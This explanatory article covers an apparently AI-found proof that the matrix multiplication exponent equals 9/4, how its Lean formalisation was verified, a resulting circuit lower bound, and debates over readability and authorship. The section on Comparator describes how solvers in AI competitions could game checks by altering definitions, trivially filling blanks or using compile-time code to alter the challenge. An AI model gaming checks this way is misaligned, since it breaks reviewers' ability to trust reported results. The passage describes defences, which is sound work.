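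The paper on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, is related to the paper on ω but does not seem to be a step in the proof. It shows that the number of linear operations needed for N data points grows like N × (log N)^(1/2), up to a small change in the exponent 1/2. Aaronson saw it appear the same evening and described it as another release with matching upper and lower bounds. According to 闻乐, OpenAI applied the new geometry to the Fourier transform, integer multiplication and matrix multiplication.

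### Old tools and new ones

As of 5 December, eleven days after the release, Zhou's paper was the closest thing to an exposition of the lower bound. It reformulates the new geometry and extends it to other tensors. Zhou, of Tsinghua University, had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol prepare the manuscript under detailed instructions.

Zhou's disclosure about the use of AI helps clarify what was new. Before the November releases, Zhou had directed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to look for spectral points that would give better lower bounds than flattenings, with ω > 2 as a central target. Neither model found one.

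After the release, Zhou had GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol study OpenAI's papers and return to the earlier questions, and the models quickly solved several of them. Zhou attributes this especially to two new tools, the geometric prices and what the November paper calls exact spectral extension. The second tool adds points for a network's inner nodes to an existing price system. The lowest price over all placements of these points equals the highest price of anything the network can supply.

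The goal and the general framework predate the November papers, since anyone who knew Strassen's theory could see that a suitable spectral point would prove ω > 2. Sorting networks are older still. The tripod comes from the well-established geometry of CAT(0) spaces, in which triangles are never fatter than in flat space. The November papers added a proof that every spectral point corresponds to a set of points in such a space, and a way of using element distinctness to show that a suitable one exists.

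Whether this is a new theory is partly a matter of taste. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, whom 闻乐 quotes, thinks it may be the first time an AI has built a theory outside the "convex hull" of existing mathematics, meaning that it did more than combine known ideas. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had argued a year earlier that AI models were excellent students who could not yet come up with new questions or frameworks. He now called the geometry paper possibly the first substantial counterexample. Their case is strongest for the prices, which Zhou's own search had lacked, and weaker for the question the prices answer, which came from Strassen's theory decades earlier.

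It is hard to tell from the finished proof in what order the model found its parts. The tripod turns the October inequality into an equality, so the model could have started from the known value of 9/4 and worked out what prices it would need. It could also have developed the flat geometry for one of the other problems and applied it to matrix multiplication later. The written proof begins by assuming a faster algorithm, but the model may have found that step last, after the compression and the limit for distinctness tests. All seven manuscripts have the same date, so the dates don't help.

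## How the proof was checked

By 5 December no referee had reported on the 111-page paper. Confidence in the theorem depends on a second version of the proof, written in Lean, which an outside project had run through two separate checking programs.

### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains statements and proofs, both in code. This very small example proves that the order of addition doesn't matter for whole numbers:

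```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement ends at the sign `:=`, and the proof follows it. Here the proof only points to a fact already in Lean's library. For harder theorems the author writes longer instructions, which Lean expands into a complete record of logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step obeys the rules and that the steps together yield the statement. The kernel runs the same check whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

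*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article by the IT company noze, explains what can still go wrong. An author can declare extra axioms, which are assumed without proof, or leave a gap marked with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. Mathlib, the large library that most Lean proofs build on, uses three standard axioms, and any others would need an explanation.

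A wrong statement is harder to detect. If the theorem in the code differs from the one in the paper's title, the kernel will still accept a correct proof of that theorem without warning. Only a reader who understands both the code and the title can notice the difference.

A mistake in the definition of ω, for example, could make a theorem about it worthless. The definition uses an infimum, the largest number that no member of a set falls below, and Mathlib defines the infimum of an empty set of real numbers as 0. If an error in the code meant that no program ever counted as multiplying two matrices, the set of achievable exponents would be empty and ω would be 0. The theorem that ω is at most 9/4 would then be true but worthless. A proof that ω equals 9/4 gives some protection against such mistakes, because that statement would be false if ω were 0, but someone still has to read the definition.

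### The challenge file

OpenAI put the statement and its definitions into a separate file, called a challenge. Maier, who read it, describes it as short and readable.

The programs in the file are arithmetic circuits without division. They can use constants and the entries of the two matrices, and each addition, subtraction or multiplication counts as one operation. Each output must equal the matching entry of the product as a polynomial.

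That condition is stricter than getting the right numbers. In arithmetic modulo 2, x² and x have the same value at 0 and at 1, but they are different polynomials. A program that computed a₁₁²b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ as the first entry would be right for every pair of 2-by-2 matrices modulo 2 but would still fail the test. This cannot happen over the rational numbers, where two polynomials that agree everywhere are the same. The theorem doesn't directly limit programs that exploit such coincidences in a finite field, and neither does the paper's bound, which is also about formal circuits.

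The file defines ω as the infimum of the exponents τ for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in at most a constant times n^τ operations. The theorem states that ω = 9/4 over every field.

The statement is an equality, so the Lean code has to prove both the lower and the upper bound. OpenAI's October papers had proved the upper bound only for the complex numbers, and several mathematicians had since proved it again in their own ways. According to Maier, the formalisation also includes exact exponents for rectangular matrices.

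### What Comparator adds

A short statement is useful only if the long proof proves it. The tool Comparator checks this. It takes two files, according to its documentation, Lean's *Comparator*. The challenge file contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The solution file, supplied by whoever claims to have a proof, repeats the theorem with the proof filled in.

The obvious way to cheat would be to keep the theorem's wording but change the definition of one of its terms. For example, a solution could define cost so that additions are not counted. Comparator therefore compares every definition the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and rejects the solution if any of them differ. It then checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and it runs the whole solution through the kernel.

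Comparator also builds the solution in a sandbox, which keeps it from changing other files. Compiling a Lean file can run other code, which a malicious file could use to alter the challenge. For the same reason, users must not compile the solution before running the test.

Comparator has these precautions because Lean FRO, an organisation that develops Lean, built it for a series of AI competitions in mathematics, where entrants could gain by exploiting a loophole instead of finding a proof. The documentation also warns about challenges that leave a definition for the solver to fill in. If a challenge has a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, the solver can fill it with "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. A challenge to find the value of ω would have the same weakness, since "ω" would be a correct answer. OpenAI's challenge avoids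 this by specifying the value 9/4.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge itself is right. But it lets a person who wants to know what the computer has verified read one short file instead of a quarter of a million lines of code.

### Division and the constant

The formal theorem is slightly narrower than the one in the paper.

| | Lean challenge | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | addition, subtraction, multiplication | the same, and division |
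| Fields | every field | every field |
| Exponent | exactly 9/4 | exactly 9/4 |
| Bound for a given n | none | at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions, rounded up |

A lower bound for programs that never divide might not hold for programs that do. In 1973, Strassen showed how to remove the divisions from a program without changing the exponent, at least for infinite fields, so over those fields a lower bound on the exponent also holds for programs that divide.

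Each term in an entry of the matrix product AB is one entry of A times one entry of B, so it has degree 2. The method relies on this because a computation can then discard every term of degree 3 or more. For example, the quotient 1/(1 + y) equals the infinite series 1 − y + y² − y³ + ⋯, so the computation keeps only 1 − y + y².

Such a series exists only if the divisor has a non-zero constant term. So the first step is to choose a fixed number p for each input, in such a way that no divisor in the program is zero when the inputs take these values. Each input then becomes p + y. For every intermediate result f, the new program keeps track of a constant part f₀, a linear part f₁ and a quadratic part f₂. If the old program computed a quotient h = f/g, the new one computes

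- h₀ = f₀/g₀
- h₁ = (f₁ − h₀g₁)/g₀
- h₂ = (f₂ − h₀g₂ − h₁g₁)/g₀

The constant parts don't depend on the matrices, so one can compute them in advance. Dividing by g₀ then means multiplying by a fixed number. The quadratic parts of the outputs are the entries of the matrix product, with the variables y in place of the matrix entries.

For example, a program might compute ab by dividing a by 1/b. If a = 0 + x and b = 1 + y, then 1/b is 1 − y + y² up to degree 2. The formulas give h₀ = 0, h₁ = x and h₂ = xy. The quadratic part, h₂, is the product of the two variables, and the new program computes it without dividing by any expression that contains x or y.

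Each old operation turns into at most eight new ones. A factor of 8 has no effect on ω.

The factor of one half in the paper's bound for a given n comes from the same conversion. In the formulas above, h₁g₁ is the only product of two varying quantities, and converting a multiplication also produces only one such product. A program with L multiplications and divisions therefore needs only L products of linear expressions. Each expression may mix entries of both matrices, so a product has the form (u + v)(u′ + v′), where u and u′ come from A and v and v′ come from B. Only uv′ and u′v combine entries of A with entries of B, and the other two terms must cancel in the end. This leaves 2L products of the type in Strassen's table. There must be at least n^(9/4) of these, so L is at least n^(9/4)/2.

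Go Check Yourself reports that OpenAI's notes on the Lean code list the bound for each n as not formalised. Lean has checked that ω = 9/4, and the bound follows from this by the classical argument above.

### Finite fields

A finite field may not contain suitable numbers p. For example, a program over the field with two elements may divide by b² + b, which is a nonzero polynomial but equals zero at both b = 0 and b = 1.

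The solution is to move to a larger field, such as the field of all fractions of polynomials in a new variable t with coefficients from the original field. This field is infinite, and for b = t the divisor becomes t² + t, which is not zero. Any program over the original field is also a program over the larger one, where Strassen's method works.

Programs with division therefore cannot beat 9/4 in arithmetic modulo 2. If they could, removing their divisions would give programs over the larger field that also beat 9/4, which the formal theorem rules out for every field. The upper bound still holds when division is allowed, because programs don't have to use it.

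### Who wrote the code and who read it

It is not clear who wrote the Lean code for the November theorem. When OpenAI released the October collection, it promised to add more formalisations "as we obtain them", without naming an author.

A model probably wrote nearly all of the formal proof. Not counting Mathlib, the code that leads to the theorem has 257,771 lines in 592 files, about 70 times as many lines as the Lean version of Pass's proof of the upper bound. If OpenAI had started from nothing on 2 October, when the manuscript on the upper bound was finished, it would have had to produce almost 4,900 lines a day. Some of the code may be older, but people don't write formal proofs nearly that fast.

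OpenAI had used models to formalise proofs before. According to noze, the files for the ten results of August list Astra as the model, Codex as the software it ran in, and one week as the total time. In September GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. So the model that wrote the November code may not be the one that found the argument.

It is also unknown who wrote the challenge file. OpenAI's files include an entry for whether anyone has reviewed the formalisation. In August the entry was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent had reviewed it. In the repository with the November proof, the entry is "unchecked". The entry covers only what OpenAI has recorded. At least one outsider, Maier, had read the challenge by 30 November, but Maier did not run the code and knew of no outsider who had put it through Comparator.

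Go Check Yourself ran the code soon afterwards and published its results on 5 December. It compiled everything from source against an unmodified copy of Mathlib, using none of OpenAI's build scripts. It then checked the result with Lean's own kernel and with nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, and both accepted it. A false step would get through only if both kernels wrongly accepted it. The proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the three standard axioms.

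This test covers the proof's steps and axioms. Comparing the theorem with the challenge file is a separate step, specific to Comparator.

Go Check Yourself also tested one of the intermediate theorems, which sets a minimum size for networks that test distinctness. A theorem of the form "every such network is large" is trivially true if no such network exists, for example because of a mistake in the definition. To rule this out, the project constructed an ordinary logic circuit for every list size in the theorem (2^w words of 2w bits each, with w at least 1) and proved in Lean that it tests distinctness. The circuit compares all pairs of words, and its size is at most four times the square of the number of input bits, or 1,024 gates for four words of four bits. Another of the project's Lean proofs translates any such circuit into a network, so the networks the theorem describes do exist. The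 project also planted two errors in its own additions, and the checks caught both.

Human readers have played a smaller part. Faisal reports that two outside mathematicians read the published proof closely enough to find a further result in it, but Go Check Yourself still listed peer review as open on 5 December. OpenAI had worked differently in May, when one of its models solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. According to noze, the company sent that proof privately to mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper.

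The Lean code doesn't entirely replace this kind of reading. It proves the theorem, but it doesn't follow the paper line by line, and it derives the limit for distinctness without the companion papers that the paper cites. The 111-page paper could therefore contain an error or a gap even though the theorem is correct.

### The October withdrawals

In October, readers found errors of this kind, and OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three were about algebraic geometry, not matrix multiplication, and had no Lean proof. Maier attributed the withdrawals to a sign error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at the frontier.

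Of the 719 top-line results that remained, 300 had Lean proofs, which is the 42% that Leech and colleagues report. This figure appears to be a share of the manuscripts, so we can't tell from it how many of the 372 result families have a complete formal proof. OpenAI had warned readers, in a repository notice quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

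Of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs, three were withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is a poor estimate of the true error rate because readers had had only a day to look for errors, and a sign error is easy to miss in a long, fluent proof. In Lean, a sign error would normally stop the proof because the two sides of an equation would no longer match.

A single sign error invalidated three papers, which may have depended on one another, as OpenAI's November papers do. The risk is smaller for the result on ω, because an error in a companion paper would not invalidate the Lean proof.

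On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the 300 formal proofs matched the original problems. A person checking the whole collection would have to read hundreds of definitions from many areas of mathematics, but checking the ω result means reading only one short file about a quantity that specialists have defined in the same way for decades.

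## Who wrote the paper and what its readers found

The 111-page paper names only OpenAI as its author. OpenAI attributes the manuscripts in its repository to a model, so the model presumably wrote the text as well as finding the proof. The company has not disclosed whether anyone edited the paper. The best evidence that no specialist did is that two outside readers found a landmark theorem about circuits that the paper does not highlight.

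### From edited papers to a standard procedure

People had a larger part in OpenAI's earlier papers. In May, an internal model generated the proof of Erdős's geometry problem in one go, and people then improved the exposition with Codex. For the ten results that OpenAI released in August, the model found the arguments, and people worked with it to turn them into manuscripts. The model formalised each argument in Lean only afterwards, according to a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes.

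Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the ten problems, received a draft write-up a couple of days before the August release but was too busy to look at it.

The model seems to have done nearly all the writing in October. OpenAI described a standard procedure for almost all of the 722 manuscripts and listed as an exception a write-up that people had edited, which it would have little reason to do if people had edited the others too. The dates also suggest this. The manuscripts that Aaronson highlights in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) are dated from 23 September to 5 October. If the rest of the collection comes from the same thirteen days, the model finished about 55 papers a day, far more than a small team could edit carefully.

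OpenAI has not published an account of how the November paper was written. It probably used the October procedure, because the paper is in the same repository. A person may still have chosen the title or asked the model for a rewrite, and neither would leave a visible trace. OpenAI also didn't introduce the paper to readers. Aaronson, who was watching the new files appear that night, remarked that OpenAI and Anthropic no longer bothered with press releases and just uploaded papers.

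### The theorem that two readers noticed

After the paper's release, Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that one of its steps gives a result about Boolean circuits that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. New Scientist reported their finding on 4 December, and Faisal summarised the report the next day.

A Boolean circuit is made of gates, each of which reads two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. There are sixteen possible two-input gates. Any number of later gates can use a gate's output, and the size of a circuit is its number of gates.

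Three gates are enough to test whether two 2-bit words are different. One XOR compares the first bits, another compares the second bits, and an OR combines the results. No circuit can do it with fewer, because a function that depends on all n of its inputs needs at least n − 1 two-input gates to combine them, and here n is 4.

The step Zamir and Williams noticed is Theorem 2.2, a lower bound on the size of tensor networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. If the list has 2^w words of 2w bits each, for a total of n = 2w × 2^w bits, the network's size must exceed n × w^η for some fixed η > 0 once w is large enough.

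Since w is roughly the logarithm of n, the bound amounts to n times a power of log n. For w = 20, for example, the list has about 42 million bits, and the base-2 logarithm of 42 million is 25.3. Any Boolean circuit translates into a network only a few times larger, so circuits for this task must also grow faster than every constant multiple of n. Faisal describes this as the first such bound for a non-trivial problem.

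Zamir was confident that the result is correct and thought that extending the Lean check to it would take only a little more mathematics. Go Check Yourself published such an extension on 5 December. Its version states that a circuit needs more than (w^η − 3)/4 gates per input bit.

Faisal writes that OpenAI had not flagged the result anywhere in the paper. That seems true of the result's importance, but less so of the mathematics behind it. According to Go Check Yourself, the paper's Proposition 2.3 gives the translation from circuits to networks in prose. The model had therefore written down the ingredients of the circuit bound, apparently without pointing out that they broke a barrier half a century old.

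Anyone who worked on circuit complexity would have put this in the abstract, so its omission strongly suggests that nobody from that field edited the paper before it came out. The omission doesn't prove the claim in Faisal's headline that nobody at OpenAI noticed, and the company did not respond to New Scientist's request for comment, so that remains unknown.

Zamir and Williams may not have been the first to see it. Zhou credits a superlinear bound for Boolean circuits (one that grows faster than any multiple of n) to someone named Weis. Zhou's paper first appeared in November, before the New Scientist report, but Zhou has revised it since and may have added the credit then, so it is unclear who was first.

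### Fifty years of linear bounds

Most Boolean functions need very large circuits, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2^1024, or about 10^308, functions of ten input bits, but at most about 10^134 circuits with 30 gates. Almost every function of ten bits therefore needs more than 30 gates.

The counting argument doesn't identify a particular hard function. One can define a hard function artificially, such as the first function in alphabetical order that no circuit with n² gates computes, but working out its values would take an enormous search. Researchers wanted a bound for natural problems, but for those they could only prove that circuits need some constant times n gates.

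The usual method, gate elimination, explains why. Suppose an input x feeds an AND gate. Setting x to 0 makes the gate's output 0 whatever its other input is, so one can delete the gate and simplify every gate it feeds. This leaves a circuit for the same kind of problem with one fewer input. If removing some input always deletes at least three gates, repeating this about n times shows that the original circuit had at least about 3n gates.

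A more careful case analysis may show that four gates disappear at each step, but this only improves the constant. For a superlinear bound, the number of gates removed per step would have to keep growing with n. XOR gates are particularly hard to handle, because fixing one input of an XOR gate turns it into a copy of the other input or its negation. This removes the gate, but the gates that use its output may not get any simpler.

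The reference list of *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) gives an idea of how fast such bounds have improved. It includes two linear bounds that Claus-Peter Schnorr published in 1974, and later papers in the list have bounds of 2.5n, 3n, 3.1n and 4n in their titles. The list also includes a bound of 4.5n for circuits that cannot use XOR gates. The paper itself, from the same month as the ω theorem, proves a bound of about 2.43n for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

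The bound from OpenAI's paper grows faster than all of these, but it may overtake them only for extremely long lists. Nobody has extracted a value for η, but it cannot be larger than 1, because sorting tests distinctness with a number of gates proportional to n × w. For several possible values of η, the table shows the w (half the word length) at which Go Check Yourself's version of the bound would reach 4n gates.

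| η | Value of w at which the bound reaches 4n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 1/2 | 361 |
| 1/10 | 6.1 trillion |
| 1/100 | about 10^128 |

A list with w = 361 would already have more than 10^108 words. The theorem also holds only from some unspecified value of w onward, which could be larger than the one in the table. For any circuit someone might build, the old bounds could well still be better. Researchers care about the new bound because nobody had been able to prove that the number of gates per input bit grows at all.

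### What it means for P versus NP

Any algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of n can be converted into circuits whose size is also bounded by a fixed power of n. So to prove P ≠ NP, it would be enough to show that for one problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as 3-SAT, the smallest circuits that solve it eventually outgrow every power of n.

Distinctness cannot be that problem, because sorting solves it with circuits of size at most proportional to n log n. For a million bits, n log n is about 20 million, whereas n² is a trillion. A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that a problem's circuit size outgrows n², n³ and every higher power of n.

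Zhou has extended the superlinear bound to certain encodings of SAT, the general version of 3-SAT. This is closer to the goal, since a fast algorithm for SAT would imply P = NP. But a superlinear bound doesn't rule out a fast algorithm, because a problem whose circuits need n log n gates, or even n³, can still have one.

The result therefore matters to P versus NP mostly because it changes expectations. As an illustration, Zamir said that a chance he had put at 1% the day before might now be 5%, though he said this does not make a proof likely. Evidence would justify that change if it were about five times as likely to appear when a proof is within reach as when it isn't.

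Aaronson had become more optimistic even before New Scientist's report. On 25 November, with the lower bound on ω and several other recent results in mind, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

How much optimism the result justifies depends on whether the new technique can prove larger bounds for harder problems. Zamir says that researchers do not yet understand how the model arrived at this bound. Until they do, they can hardly judge whether the same ideas could give n^1.1 for SAT, let alone more than every power of n. If the technique can never gain more than a few logarithms, there is much less reason for optimism than if the bound is small only because this problem is easy.

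### Papers that specialists struggle to read

Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". Maier was kinder, finding its structure clear but the paper long, new and dependent on other new manuscripts. They can both be right, because a paper can have a sensible list of sections and still be very hard to follow line by line. Zamir was also reading it as a specialist who wanted to know why the argument works.

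The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had made similar complaints in October about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than the standard method guarantees. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In text messages that her husband, Aaronson, published the next day, she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

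Moshkovitz gave the example of a test the proof uses to check whether a piece of data follows a particular code. To use such a test, a reader needs to know its completeness, which is the chance that correct data pass, and its soundness, which is a limit on how often bad data pass. Authors normally state these two numbers together, but she had to ask Astra for them, and it assembled the answer from claims throughout the paper.

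She also found many of the citations irrelevant or confusing. The paper invoked earlier work without explaining why it could be used despite known impossibility results. This is a serious gap, because specialists will first want to know how the new argument avoids those results. But she did not reject the mathematics. She thought there was much to learn from it and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

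A clearer text might still not explain where an idea came from. Yuen found the August narration of the model's thinking about his problem on repeated quantum games interesting but opaque. In it, the model stated the problem, made an intuitive leap to the right mathematical object and then calculated that the object worked. Yuen thought he could check the calculations in perhaps an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would try this approach.

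OpenAI acknowledged on 6 October that its papers needed work, and committed to improving the citations, mathematical exposition and presentation in future releases. It also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI.

The ω paper came out exactly seven weeks later, so the promise applied to it. A reader-friendly paper would at least have stated that it contained the first superlinear circuit bound. Still, it isn't fair to judge a whole release by one specialist's complaint, and the October papers may have been worse.

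OpenAI also calls the collection "raw research data", according to Maier. That description lowers expectations of the writing, but it fits poorly with the promise of better exposition and with manuscripts that have titles, theorems and bibliographies. In practice, much of the explaining is left to outsiders. They explained the upper bound quickly, with Shpilka's exposition appearing on 27 October, three weeks after OpenAI's release, but the argument for the lower bound is much longer.

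These complaints give little reason to doubt the theorems. Aaronson, who relayed Moshkovitz's criticisms, later wrote that he assumes by default that proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct, and that it may take years to understand them.

### Whose name goes on the proof

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). There was no agreement on how to credit these contributions. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

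The usual argument for crediting only people is that an author has to answer for the work. Authors reply to questions, correct mistakes and acknowledge the ideas they used, and they can lose their reputation if they don't, whereas a model has no reputation to lose. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood gave an example of the problem in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a Scientific American article about the geometry proof of May. The proof contained ideas very similar to some in the literature and did not credit them. Wood said that a human who knew those results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice", and that AI tends to present every idea as its own.

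If the model worked from a single prompt, no person devised the new part of the ω paper's argument. Naming the employee who typed the prompt would credit them with a theorem they may not understand. Under a rule that only people get credit, the paper would have to appear without an author, or with credit only for the earlier mathematicians whose work it uses.

Listing the model as an author is more accurate in such a case because it shows readers what produced the argument. It also helps them distinguish a proof that a model found alone from one that a mathematician found with a model's help. But a name like Claude covers many versions with very different abilities, and none of them can take responsibility for a paper after publication.

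A company can withdraw a manuscript, as OpenAI did three times in October, and people can hold it to its promises. This is a reasonable case for naming OpenAI as the author, though the company's October announcement, which also does so, doesn't give a reason. The drawback is that "OpenAI" on the title page could equally mean that a model worked alone or that a team of employees planned the proof and rewrote every section.

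Informal usage is also inconsistent. Within a few paragraphs, Aaronson credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "Alpöge/Anthropic", a mathematician and a company, and the upper bound on ω to OpenAI, but writes that "the AI" proved the lower bound. Independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had just appeared from both companies. By the companies' own conventions, one proof would be credited to a company and the other to a model.

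The circuit bound is even harder to credit to anyone. The model wrote down the mathematics, and Zamir and Williams recognised what it meant. Zamir took this as evidence that deciding which questions and ideas matter is still a job for people, at least for now. Zhou calls the result Weis's bound. Less than two weeks after the paper came out, the result had three possible names, though the paper carries none of them.
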